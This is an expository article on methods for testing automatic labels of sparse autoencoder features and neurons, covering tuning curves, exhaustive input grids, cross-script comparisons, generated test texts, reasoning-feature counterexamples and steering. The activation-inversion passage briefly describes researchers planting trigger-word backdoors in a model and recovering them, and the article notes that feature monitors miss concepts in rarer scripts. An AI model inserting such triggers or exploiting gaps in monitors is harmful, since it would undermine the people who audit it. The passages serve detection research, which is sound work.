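A tuning curve for one property can make different features look the same. Gurnee and colleagues show three features, all active between about 20 and 45 characters into the line. When they separated the results by line width, one feature was active at every width, another preferred long lines, and the third preferred positions close to the end of the line. The label "20 to 45 characters into the line" fits all three but fully describes only the first.

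The decision to break a line also depends on the next word, so the researchers plotted feature activation on a grid of characters remaining against next-token length. Some features respond to the approaching end of the line whatever the next token is. Others are active only where the next token is too long for the remaining space, on one side of a diagonal. A third group is active where the token only just fits, and these features make a line break less likely. A sweep over the remaining space alone would show the first two groups becoming active near the end of the line, but it wouldn't show that the second group also depends on the next token's length. The grid is slightly blurred because it uses the length of the actual next token, which isn't always the one the model expected.

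The swept property also affects the model's output. When the researchers replaced the activation pattern for 42 characters with the average pattern for another count, the model's line-break prediction changed to match the new count.

But wrapped prose doesn't contain everything that could affect the count. The parts of the model that look back to the previous line break also look back to "@@" in listings of code changes, where it marks a place a new count might sensibly begin. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminum, the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. They then tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely prediction. The few that disrupted it badly mostly came from code or were separators of some kind. The label "characters since the last line break" may therefore be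 wrong in some code. This is a guess, because the researchers report the effect on the predictions and on where the model looks back to, not on the ten counting features.

### The same sweep in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of this work on open-weight models. It took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them at 150 characters, and averaged each SAE feature's activation at each position in the line. It then ranked the features by how much this average varied along the line. Ranking by correlation with position could miss a feature that peaks in the middle of the line, because its rise and fall cancel out.

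Many of the highest-ranked features had hill-shaped tuning curves. One in Llama 3.1 8B peaked near position 62 and one in Gemma 2 9B near 69, and the peaks of the top 20 features in each model covered almost the whole line. The four versions of GPT-2 predicted a line break in only 12% to 20% of the places where one belonged, compared with 78% for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-2's position features had less regular curves, with more of their activity near the ends of the line. T-Tech suspects that the training data explains the difference. Size doesn't explain it, since Pythia-410m is smaller than the largest GPT-2 but scored 64%.

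The automatic labels for these features often sounded plausible but missed their connection with position. T-Tech gives no rate of mislabelling, so it is unclear how common such failures are. Some of these labels may also be partly correct. A tuning curve shows that position affects a feature's average activation, but the feature could also respond to a kind of text, which the label might describe.

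Using only one line width leaves another ambiguity. If every line holds up to 150 characters, a token 140 characters from the last break is also about 10 characters from the next one, so a feature that peaks there may track either distance. The features that peak near 62 and 69 are less ambiguous, because the features for remaining space in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond mainly near the end of the line. Wrapping the same documents at a second width would settle most cases, since the peak would stay at the same character count if the feature tracks distance from the last break and move if it tracks distance to the next one.

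### Every sum on one grid

For small sums, an experimenter can test every possible input. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign. They plotted each feature's activations on a square grid, with a on one axis and b on the other, which shows how the feature responds to every prompt in the set.

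The shapes on the grid make the features fairly easy to label:

- A horizontal or vertical stripe means that the feature depends on one of the two numbers, for example on whether it is near 59.
- A diagonal band means that it depends on the sum, because all pairs with the same sum lie on one diagonal.
- A regular lattice of dots means that it depends on last digits, for example one number ending in 6 and the other in 9.

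For 36 + 59, features of all these kinds are active. Some track the rough size of the numbers and lead to a feature for sums near 92. Others track the last digits and lead to a feature for sums ending in 5, and the two sum features together give 95.

The labels "6 plus 9 in the last digits" and "a sum ending in 5" both predict activity on this one sum, so it can't distinguish them. The grid can, because only 200 of its 10,000 pairs have one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, whereas 1,000 have a sum ending in 5. A feature that is inactive on 2 + 3 and 41 + 14 can't be a general detector of sums ending in 5.

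The 6-plus-9 feature's examples from ordinary text include a table of astronomical measurements, a table of business costs and several academic citations, and none of them looks like an addition problem. From these examples alone, a reader could reasonably label the feature "numbers in tables and references". The grid gave the researchers a more specific hypothesis to test on these passages. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the year of publication is 36 + 1959 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the 6-plus-9 feature for a 9-plus-9 feature, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

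All 10,000 prompts in the grid have the same format, so without the corpus examples a researcher might have concluded that the feature was specific to written sums. An exhaustive grid is also possible only in a tiny domain. No list could cover every way of writing about deception, for example.

### One sentence in two alphabets

Karne held meaning fixed by using Serbian, whose two alphabets convert into each other exactly. The sentences come from news, children's educational texts and travel guides, and each has English and Russian versions.

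Karne first used the Jaccard index to measure how many features two texts share. The index divides the number of features active on both texts by the number active on at least one. The design is factorial because each comparison changes particular properties. The figures are averages over all 62 layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B.

| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
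| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language, and so wording | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

If each text has 22 active features, roughly the average in the middle layer that Karne checked, two texts with an overlap of 0.73 share about 19 of them. An overlap of 0.39 means they share about 12, and 0.13 means about 5. Many features therefore stay active when a sentence keeps its meaning but changes form completely.

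Script has a much smaller effect here than in the earlier experiment on romanized text, so some of the earlier effect probably came from romanized text being unusual. The comparison is loose, though, because the earlier experiment covered only features associated with particular languages and used a smaller model.

Karne then tested individual labels. The test uses pairs of a feature and a sentence in which the feature was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. A classifier removed features whose labels describe form, such as "Cyrillic characters", and kept those that describe content, such as "Olympic athletes". For each other version c of the sentence, Karne calculated

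miss rate(c) = pairs in which the feature is inactive on version c / all pairs

The miss rate is the complement of sensitivity, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures with generated texts instead. The table gives the miss rates for the four layers that had labels on Neuronpedia.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
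|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, features missed the sentence in Serbian Cyrillic almost five times as often as they missed an English paraphrase. Changing only the alphabet accounted for 9 percentage points of the difference, and the 95% interval for the ratio of miss rates between the alphabets runs from 1.23 to 1.48. Even in Serbian Cyrillic, though, a feature was far more likely to be active when the sentence had the right meaning, since the miss rate on unrelated sentences was about 95%.

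The way Karne chose the pairs exaggerates the gap between Serbian and the other languages. Each feature had to be active on one English and one Russian version of the sentence, and the test then used other English and Russian versions that resemble those two. No Serbian version was used to choose the pairs, so Karne treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The choice affects both Serbian alphabets equally, so it can't explain the difference between them. Choosing the pairs by English and Serbian and testing them on Russian would show how much of the gap between languages remains.

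Karne recorded features only at the last token of each sentence, because averages and maximums over the whole sentence did not separate related sentences from unrelated ones as cleanly. A feature for Olympic athletes that was active on an athlete's name but inactive at the last token would therefore count as a miss. A monitor that checks every token would still detect it, so the miss rates may be higher than such a monitor's would be.

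Karne suggests that the features are less reliable on forms of text that are rarer in training. English accounts for about 40–45% of web pages, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and more Serbian websites seem to use Latin letters than Cyrillic. The miss rates at every layer match this order, but so do the token counts. An average sentence takes 26 tokens in English, 36 in Russian, 40 in Serbian Latin and 45 in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne found that the difference in token count explains only 3% of the variation in feature overlap between the two Serbian versions, but that check used the overlap averaged over all layers, not the miss rate in layer 53, where the gap between the alphabets is largest. The check makes tokenization an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The two explanations may also be connected, since tokenizers usually split rare forms of text into more pieces.

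The pattern also holds in two smaller Gemma 3 models. In the smallest, which has about a billion parameters, features in the last layer Karne tested missed 58% of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences. Karne did not test labels in any other model family.

### Whether the label or the feature is at fault

Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave almost the same ratio between the alphabets at layer 53 (1.35 and 1.36). Karne concludes that the fault probably lies in the features, not in either labeller. The formula supports this conclusion better than the agreement does, because a miss depends only on activations. Labels matter only when the classifier removes features that describe form, and skipping that step hardly changed the results.

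But Karne also checked 60 of the misses by hand and found that the labels were often at fault too. The label fitted the feature's top-activating examples at least partly in 92% of these cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. In the rest, the feature was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that the label didn't describe in any language. For instance, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The label was wrong about the English version, and it matched the feature's inactivity on the Serbian Cyrillic version only by accident.

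Karne inspected only misses, so the 34.6% is not the rate at which labels fail in Serbian Cyrillic. Calculating that rate would require finding all the sentences that contain a feature's labelled concept, including those on which the feature was active, and counting the misses among them. Karne was also the only annotator.

A label that describes only part of what activates a feature can be rewritten, and examples from several languages might help. But if a feature is less active in Serbian Cyrillic, a better label can only warn the reader, so an auditor who wants to detect the concept in that alphabet needs other features as well. Karne points out that a more general feature may be active where the specific one isn't, much as a second Arabic-script feature was active wherever the first was inactive on "al-".

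### Five features about coffee

Karne could hold meaning fixed because the sentences came with professional translations. Varying meaning by small amounts is harder, since someone has to decide which words fit one label better than a similar one. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, where more than 150 labels mention coffee.

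Sometimes a single contrasting word refuted a label. A feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", and seems to respond to the token "coff". Another had a label about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but responded just as readily to the exposure of a photograph.

Layer 18 has five features whose labels all concern coffee. For each label, the researchers chose ten words or phrases that should fit it better than the other four. The list for the café feature included "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar", and the list for the drinks feature included "Sauvignon Blanc". They measured every feature on every list and rescaled the results to make the features comparable. If the labels distinguish the features, each list should score highest on the feature it was written for.

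| List written for the label | Score of that feature | Highest-scoring feature |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | Coffee-related experiences (3.38) |
| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | The same feature |
| Coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | Cafés and coffee culture (1.81) |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | The same feature |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | Coffee and related terms (4.16) |

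Ronge and colleagues conclude that the labels can't be used to tell the features apart. That is fair overall, because two of the five lists matched the right feature, and random matching would get one right on average. The café label did better, since its feature scored well above the others on its own list. But each list had ten phrases and the test wasn't repeated with different ones, so it's hard to say whether other phrases would give the same result.

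The word lists were also an unfair test for at least one feature. The feature for wine and coffee is active on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", even when the word is "poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. A list of isolated drinks leaves out the context that activates it. Changing one word in a short phrase revealed this and suggests a much better label, something like "what someone is drinking". Ronge and colleagues present these cases as illustrations, not a representative sample, so the cases can't show how often a list of isolated words would make a feature look meaningless when it has a clear role in a sentence.

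No choice of stimuli could distinguish some of the labels. Gurnee and colleagues could separate three features with the same range of positions because they could also vary line width. It is much less clear what text would fit "coffee-related experience" without also fitting "coffee and its cultural significance". Two labels that make the same predictions can't be tested against each other, even if the features behind them differ. An experimenter would have to ignore the labels, find texts on which the two features respond differently, and use those to work out what to vary.

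## Tests with generated texts and counterexamples

Ronge and colleagues chose their phrases about coffee by hand, which is too slow for more than a few features. A language model can write test texts for thousands of features, but usually with too little control over the wording to produce anything like a tuning curve. Researchers mostly use these tests to measure how often a label's predictions are correct, or to look for texts on which they fail.

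### Sentences written from a label

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Both models are now out of date, but later researchers have used the same approach on SAE features. Huang's team picked 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's test, so the labels they tested were some of the best available.

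To measure sensitivity, they used sentences written by GPT-3.5 that contained words fitting each label. To measure specificity, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the label. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and left out the rest.

On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the inputs that fitted their labels (sensitivity), and only 50% of the inputs that activated them fitted the labels (specificity). Sensitivity was higher for labels about form, such as spelling, than for other labels (78% against 62%). The test counted any activation above zero, so many weak activations may have lowered the specificity. But this threshold can only have raised the sensitivity, so it doesn't explain why the neurons were inactive on about a third of the inputs that fitted their labels.

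Among the 300 neurons, OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test, although the scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken correlations. OpenAI's test used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. As Huang and colleagues point out, five random excerpts will rarely include the extra cases that an overly broad label covers.

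Some of the errors point to a better label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed had no "on" before them. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly when the researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite, turning a "negligible impact" into a "drastic impact". They found at least six such cases of opposites among 100 labels they inspected. More often, the unexpected inputs shared a clear theme unrelated to the label, as expected from polysemantic neurons.

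When text written from a label fails to activate a feature, the problem may lie in the label or in the feature. Testing several labels for the same features can help separate the two. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAEExplainer* for two layers in each of three models, scoring each label from 0 to 100 on whether text written from it activates the feature. Neuronpedia's default labels averaged between 16 and 38, depending on the layer. Labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged between 19 and 56 and scored higher in every layer. Because the features were the same, the default labels must account for part of their own low scores.

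The default label for one feature was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A language model used this label to write a sentence about an HTML button, but the feature's activation on that sentence was zero. The labelling model from He and colleagues instead produced a label about the Dart programming language and some of its libraries. Text written from that label produced an activation of 136, above the listed maximum of 81.

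They trained this labelling model to prefer labels whose generated texts activate the feature, and it averaged between 27 and 58. But the training scored each label by the highest activation among its texts, so a label full of strong trigger words can score higher than one that describes everything the feature responds to. The Dart label, which includes a file name, seems to be a result of this scoring. Some labelling agents also write their own tests as they work.

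### Sentences written without a label

Leaving out the label tests the feature more directly. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* gives GPT-4.1-mini 15 short excerpts that activate an SAE feature, with the active tokens marked. Ten are the strongest examples, and five are sampled from the rest, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. The model is asked to write ten new texts that have what the excerpts have in common and vary in the same ways. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too vague.

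The main experiment sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. Two filters reduced these to 2,061. A feature had to have at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of its examples still had to activate it after the researchers shortened them to about 20 tokens. Without the second filter, a feature that needs a long context would look insensitive because the new texts are short.

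Most of the remaining features scored well. Of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. The paper's summary that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity" is therefore easy to misread as describing a large share of them. However, the filters removed about four fifths of the sample, mostly rare features and ones that depend on longer passages, and the sensitivity of those removed features is unknown.

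These scores depend on the new texts resembling the old ones. To check this for features with high interpretability scores, annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's known examples, without knowing where each text came from.

| Source of the text | Texts | Annotators' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the feature, but failed to activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one text "unrelated" |
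| Real examples that activate the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

With so few texts, the true difference between the rates measured as 79% and 83% could be anywhere from zero to about 20 percentage points. Even so, GPT-4.1-mini writing about the wrong thing can't explain most of the failures.

The check can't show that the failed texts contained what the feature responds to. If every example contained the word "hereby" and neither the language model nor the annotator noticed, new texts without it would look right and still fail. The feature would be reliable but have a narrower trigger than anyone had noticed. Distinguishing this from a feature that responds inconsistently requires a controlled pair of texts. The distinction hardly matters to someone who relies on the label, because either way a label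 written from those examples would predict activity that doesn't occur.

A few failures occurred simply because the word meant to activate the feature came too early in the text. In about 30% of the generated texts, it came after five or fewer tokens, and these texts failed more often. This may explain three of the eight interpretable features that scored zero.

The paper's other main finding is that wider SAEs have less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with width in smaller SAEs of seven designs, trained on two models. The trend remained when the researchers weighted the features so that each SAE had the same mix of common and rare ones, so rare features don't explain it. The filters removed more features from the wider SAEs (79% at the largest size against 51% at the smallest),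 but the trend also remained when the researchers changed the cutoff for the shortened examples.

One possible cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays inactive wherever a narrower one such as "algebra" is active. The Arabic-script feature that was inactive on the prefix "al-" may be an example. A wider SAE has more narrow features that can absorb general ones, so it may give an auditor more specific labels, but the auditor would need to monitor several features to catch every instance of a general concept.

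### Features for reasoning

A label such as "reasoning" is harder to test than "watermelon", because text in which a model works through a problem is full of words like "wait", "let's" and "therefore". A feature that responds only to those words will have top examples that look like reasoning.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that researchers would usually select for this label. They took 1,000 texts from a collection of reasoning traces and 1,000 from the Pile, cut into pieces of 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation on each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

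d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The researchers took the 100 highest-ranked features as candidates. They repeated this for 22 configurations, which differed in the model, the layer, the set of reasoning traces or, in two cases, the ranking method.

For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens that activated it most on average and inserted a few into ordinary web text. They might put three at the start, scatter them through the passage, or insert a short sequence of them. If a feature tracks reasoning, adding "wait" to a passage about gardening should barely change its activation.

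In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted tokens. This count includes any feature whose average activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Each feature was also measured with whichever way of inserting the tokens worked best for it. The table shows the large effects separately for the 20 configurations that ranked features by d.

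| Model | Any effect (d of 0.2 or more) | Large effect (d of 0.8 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43–56% | 1–2% |

A few words often strongly raised the activation of a "reasoning" feature in the Gemma 3 models but almost never did in the Gemma 2 models, a big difference that the headline range does not show. The small effects are also hard to interpret without knowing how much a few unrelated tokens would raise the activation.

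A second test covered the features that didn't respond to inserted tokens. Gemini 3 Pro used each feature's strongest tokens and examples to generate a hypothesis about the pattern that activated it. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was ordinary text containing the suspected pattern, which was valid if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning examples. The second was a paraphrase of one of those examples that kept the reasoning but changed the wording, which was valid if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The process ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once there were three valid counterexamples of each kind.

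The researchers ran this search on 248 features in the main configurations. Gemini then classified each feature using all the evidence. It classified none as a genuine reasoning feature, and rejected 236 with high confidence. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given".

### Whether the definition is too strict

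Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature by three conditions, which they call intentionally strict. It must be reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text. It must not be active on non-reasoning text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning. And its activation must stay about the same when someone rewords the reasoning.

The last two conditions seem fair as a description of what "reasoning" should mean on a feature's page. An auditor who sees the label would not expect the feature to respond to "Let's break down" in a cooking column, or to stop responding when the model reasons in plainer words.

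The first condition is more questionable because reasoning includes many activities. A feature that is active whenever a model checks its own answer would be very useful, but it would be inactive on most reasoning, which involves no such check. The conditions also describe the text, not what the model does with it. A model may have to reason to predict the next word of a web page, and it can process a worked solution without reasoning much itself.

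The larger problem is that the test can find failures but doesn't measure how common they are. Karne's content features missed between 7% and 15% of English paraphrases, and at that rate 20 to 40 paraphrases would produce three misses. The two measurements aren't the same, since Karne checked only the last token and Ma and colleagues used the highest activation anywhere in the text. Still, a persistent search could probably find a few counterexamples to most feature labels, including good ones. Running the same search on features with uncontroversial labels, such as Arabic script, would show how often a sound label passes the test. If hardly any did, we could learn little about reasoning in particular from the result of zero out of 248.

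The experiments therefore show clearly that comparing reasoning with other text and taking the features that differ most is not enough to justify the label "reasoning". Many of these features deserve a narrower label, such as "phrases that open an explanation". The experiments are weaker evidence about what SAEs contain. Ma and colleagues don't rule out that some features track reasoning, and they point out that a feature could respond partly to cue words and partly to reasoning, or that the relevant information could be spread over many features. A fairer test of a single feature would vary reasoning and cue words separately, using the same four-way design as the "hereby" letters.

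### Why sparsity might favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that offers a reason for these results. In their simplified model, the activations on a piece of reasoning are

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its constant strength. The random term g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the choice of steps. It spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions. Its squared length averages 1, so b sets the typical size of this variation.

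The SAE already has exactly the right k directions, all at right angles to one another, as the columns of a matrix W. It only has to choose the feature activations z, by minimizing

‖h − Wz‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₖ|)

These are the usual SAE error and sparsity penalty, with λ setting the penalty's strength. Since the directions are at right angles, each one can be solved separately. If h has size x along a direction, the best activation for it is

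z = sign(x) · max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

The penalty thus shrinks every activation by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue lies along a single direction, so it loses λ/2 once. The varying part has a typical size of only b/√(k − 1) along each of its directions. The more directions it spreads over, the smaller each piece becomes, until nearly all of them fall below the cutoff. The theorem says that the squared length of what survives averages at most

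b² · 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. This limit falls exponentially as k grows.

For example, let a and b both be 1 and λ be 0.4, so the cutoff is 0.2. The cue keeps 0.8 of its size, or 64% of its squared size. The varying part keeps about 50% of its squared size if it spreads over 4 directions, but about 1% if it spreads over 100. The researchers prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations instead of using a penalty.

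The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on how the model represents reasoning. In the model, different pieces of reasoning have only the cue in common, because g is pure variation with no preferred direction. If the network instead had one direction that was active in all reasoning, whatever the wording, that direction would be as stable as the cue, and by the same formula the SAE would keep it just as easily. The theorem therefore shows that sparsity discards the differences between pieces of reasoning, but not that it makes an SAE keep words more readily than abstract properties.

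An even spread is also an odd assumption for an SAE, which relies on each passage containing only a few of many possible things. If a piece of reasoning used 3 of 100 possible steps, its variation would lie along 3 directions, and much more of it would survive the cutoff. The analysis also takes the SAE's directions as given and ignores how training finds them. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and it supports little beyond that.

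### Text written for a direction

Most of these tests need a label or examples from a corpus to start from. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model that needs only the direction itself. It is a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers insert a direction v into one of its early layers, and it writes a text x. Its reward in training is based on

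s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

Here hₜ(x) is the original model's activation vector at token t of the new text, and the cosine measures how closely that vector aligns with v. Computing the reward requires no label or judge, and anyone can check a text by running it through the original model.

This method resembles feature visualization, but it uses a trained text generator instead of changing pixels step by step. The texts are much more natural than most optimized images. In a separate test on activations from real passages, an AI judge rated the generated text at least as coherent as the original passage in 67% of pairs. But like optimized images, the texts show the extreme of a response, and they tend to resemble one another.

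The researchers tried the method on 512 features from an SAE with 131,000 features. With eight attempts, it produced a text that activated the feature 89% of the time. It produced a text that activated the feature more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens 31% of the time. It failed most often on features for lists and tables, at 29%, compared with 0.1% for topic features.

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote two labels for each feature, one from 16 generated texts and one from the 16 corpus passages that most strongly activated the feature. It then used each label to predict which of 40 unseen corpus passages activated the feature.

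| Label written from | Average accuracy | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus passages | 0.81 | 71% | 91% |
| Generated texts | 0.68 | 38% | 99% |

Labels from generated texts are too narrow, a fault one would expect of labels based only on extreme examples. For one feature, nearly all the generated texts described an analysis that had identified dozens of known compounds. The resulting label described the same thing and scored 0.62. The corpus passages covered many kinds of finding and led to a label about words for scientific discovery, which scored 0.88. Choosing the 16 most varied of 64 generated texts raised the average score only from 0.68 to 0.69.

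In this experiment, generated text did worst on rare features, where it ought to be most useful because a corpus has few examples of them. For the rarest quarter of the features, eight attempts produced an activating text only 62% of the time, compared with at least 97% for each of the other quarters. In that quarter, labels from generated texts scored 0.61 and labels from corpus passages scored 0.77. The gap between these scores is only a rough guide because Claude refused to label many of the rare features from generated text, so the first score covers 97 features and the second covers 128.

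De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also favours the corpus examples, which come from the same kind of text as the test passages and contain almost twice as much text as the generated examples. The test included only features with at least one activating passage in the 16 million tokens that supplied the test passages. It therefore excluded features with no corpus examples, for which generated text might be the only option.

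Results on other kinds of direction suggest that generated text can help when a corpus contains few useful examples. Researchers built 334 steering vectors for known concepts, each from the difference between texts that express the concept and texts that don't. An AI judge then saw eight texts for each vector and picked its concept from ten options. The judge was right 96% of the time with generated texts and 61% of the time with the best passages from 10 million tokens of corpus text.

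They also trained small hidden behaviours into the model, in which a trigger word such as "Norway" made it write about something unrelated, such as rage. When the method was given the direction that the hidden change adds to the model's activations, 85% of its texts mentioned the unrelated content, compared with 2% of the best corpus passages. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers tried each direction and its opposite and kept the better result. When the trigger was a three-digit code instead of a word, the method never recovered the code from the direction that detects it.

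## Tests that change the feature and watch the output

A feature's label usually describes the text that activates it. Such a label can be right about that text but wrong about how the feature affects what the model writes next. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model write about war. The feature seems to promote "war" as a metaphor, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The label "business competition" would suit someone who monitors when the feature is active, but it would mislead someone who amplifies the feature to get text about business.

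Researchers can test claims about a feature's effect by steering the model and reading what it writes. If x is the list of activations at one layer and d is the feature's direction, the steered activations are

x′ = x + c · d/‖d‖

Dividing d by its length gives a direction of length 1, so the coefficient c sets the size of the change. A positive c adds the feature and a negative c subtracts it. The later layers then run as usual on x′.

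A feature can be described by its inputs, meaning what activates it, or by its outputs, meaning what it makes the model more likely to write. Researchers call a feature output-centric if the output description fits it better.

### Describing a feature by its effect

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels from top-activating examples with labels from two methods based on the model's output. VocabProj takes the model's last step, which scores every possible next token, and applies it directly to the feature's direction. It then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini turned each list into a description.

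The researchers tested each description in two ways. For inputs, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones, and the description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. For outputs, they steered the model separately with the feature and with each of two random features, which produced three sets of texts. GPT-4o mini then used the description to pick the set that came from the described feature. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

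Labels from top examples did far better on inputs. For one set of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, 56% of them passed, compared with 20% for VocabProj and 25% for TokenChange. The results on outputs were much closer:

| SAE features | Top examples | VocabProj | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, activations passed between layers | 49.2% | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, activations inside layers | 49.6% | 48.2% | 53.1% |
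| GPT-2 small, activations passed between layers | 44.1% | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-2 small, activations inside layers | 34.0% | 38.3% | 36.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of two to three percentage points, so only the Gemma row shows a clear advantage for output descriptions. The paper reports the same advantage throughout its main comparison, which includes the Gemma row, but the other three rows come from its additional results and don't support it well. The evidence that output descriptions are a poor guide to inputs is therefore stronger than the evidence that labels from top examples are a poor guide to effects on output. Those labels also beat guessing in three of the four rows, so knowing what activates a feature helps somewhat in predicting its effect.

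Giving the labelling model both the top examples and the promoted tokens usually worked better than either alone. In Gemma, the combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features in Gemma by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. This comparison covered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so it doesn't show how often a typical label fails to describe the feature's effect.

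Output descriptions can also suggest inputs for features that have no known examples. The researchers took 1,850 such features and wrote prompts from the tokens each one promotes. They activated 62% of the features learned from activations passed between layers, but only 9% of those learned from activations inside layers. In 73% of the successes, the prompt contained only a marker for the start of the text and a single token. Such prompts show that the features can be active, but not that they respond to the same token in an ordinary sentence. A comparison with random tokens would have shown how much the output descriptions helped.

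Both methods describe a feature's effect as a list of tokens, which won't work for every feature. For example, no word expresses the effect of a feature that tracks how many characters the model has written since the last line break.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature one score for its inputs and another for its effect. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they added the feature strongly to the prompt "In my experience," and calculated

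(1 − r/V) · p

where p is the probability of the listed token that the model ranks highest, r is that token's rank, and V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The output score is the increase in this quantity caused by steering.

Arad and colleagues scored 2,600 features in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Their scatter plot shows that few features scored high on both, but they don't give a percentage.

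One feature with an input score of 0.82 is active on the word "primary". Its output score is close to zero, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Another feature has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair. Its input score is 0, so the tokens that activate it most are not the hair words it promotes. Labelling it "hair" based on steering would correctly describe its effect but probably not when it is active.

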